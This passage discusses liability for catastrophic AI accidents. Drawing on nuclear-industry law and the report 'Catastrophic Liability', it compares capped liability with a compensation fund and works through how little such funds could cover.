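Nuclear liability law offers a model for compensating victims. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that a 1957 US law, the Price-Anderson Act, caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Victims should be paid quickly, but the damage could be much larger than the cap. Nuclear operators are also liable for harm that other people cause if poor security made it possible. Under the same rule, an AI developer would have to pay for harm that criminals caused with model weights it had failed to protect.

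Even a large fund might cover only a small part of the damage. The developer in the earlier example risked an accident that would do $20 billion of damage to other people. Its $500 million deposit would pay them 2.5 cents for each dollar they lost. If five developers each put $2 billion into a shared fund, it could cover half of the damage, but nothing would be left for a second accident.

Kierans and colleagues think developers might adopt strict safety standards in exchange for a limit on their liability. But victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the limit, so developers would have less reason to prevent the worst accidents. A law could instead require a fund for quick payments and leave developers liable for the rest. Victims might never collect the full amount from a bankrupt company, but its shareholders would lose their investment before taxpayers had to help.
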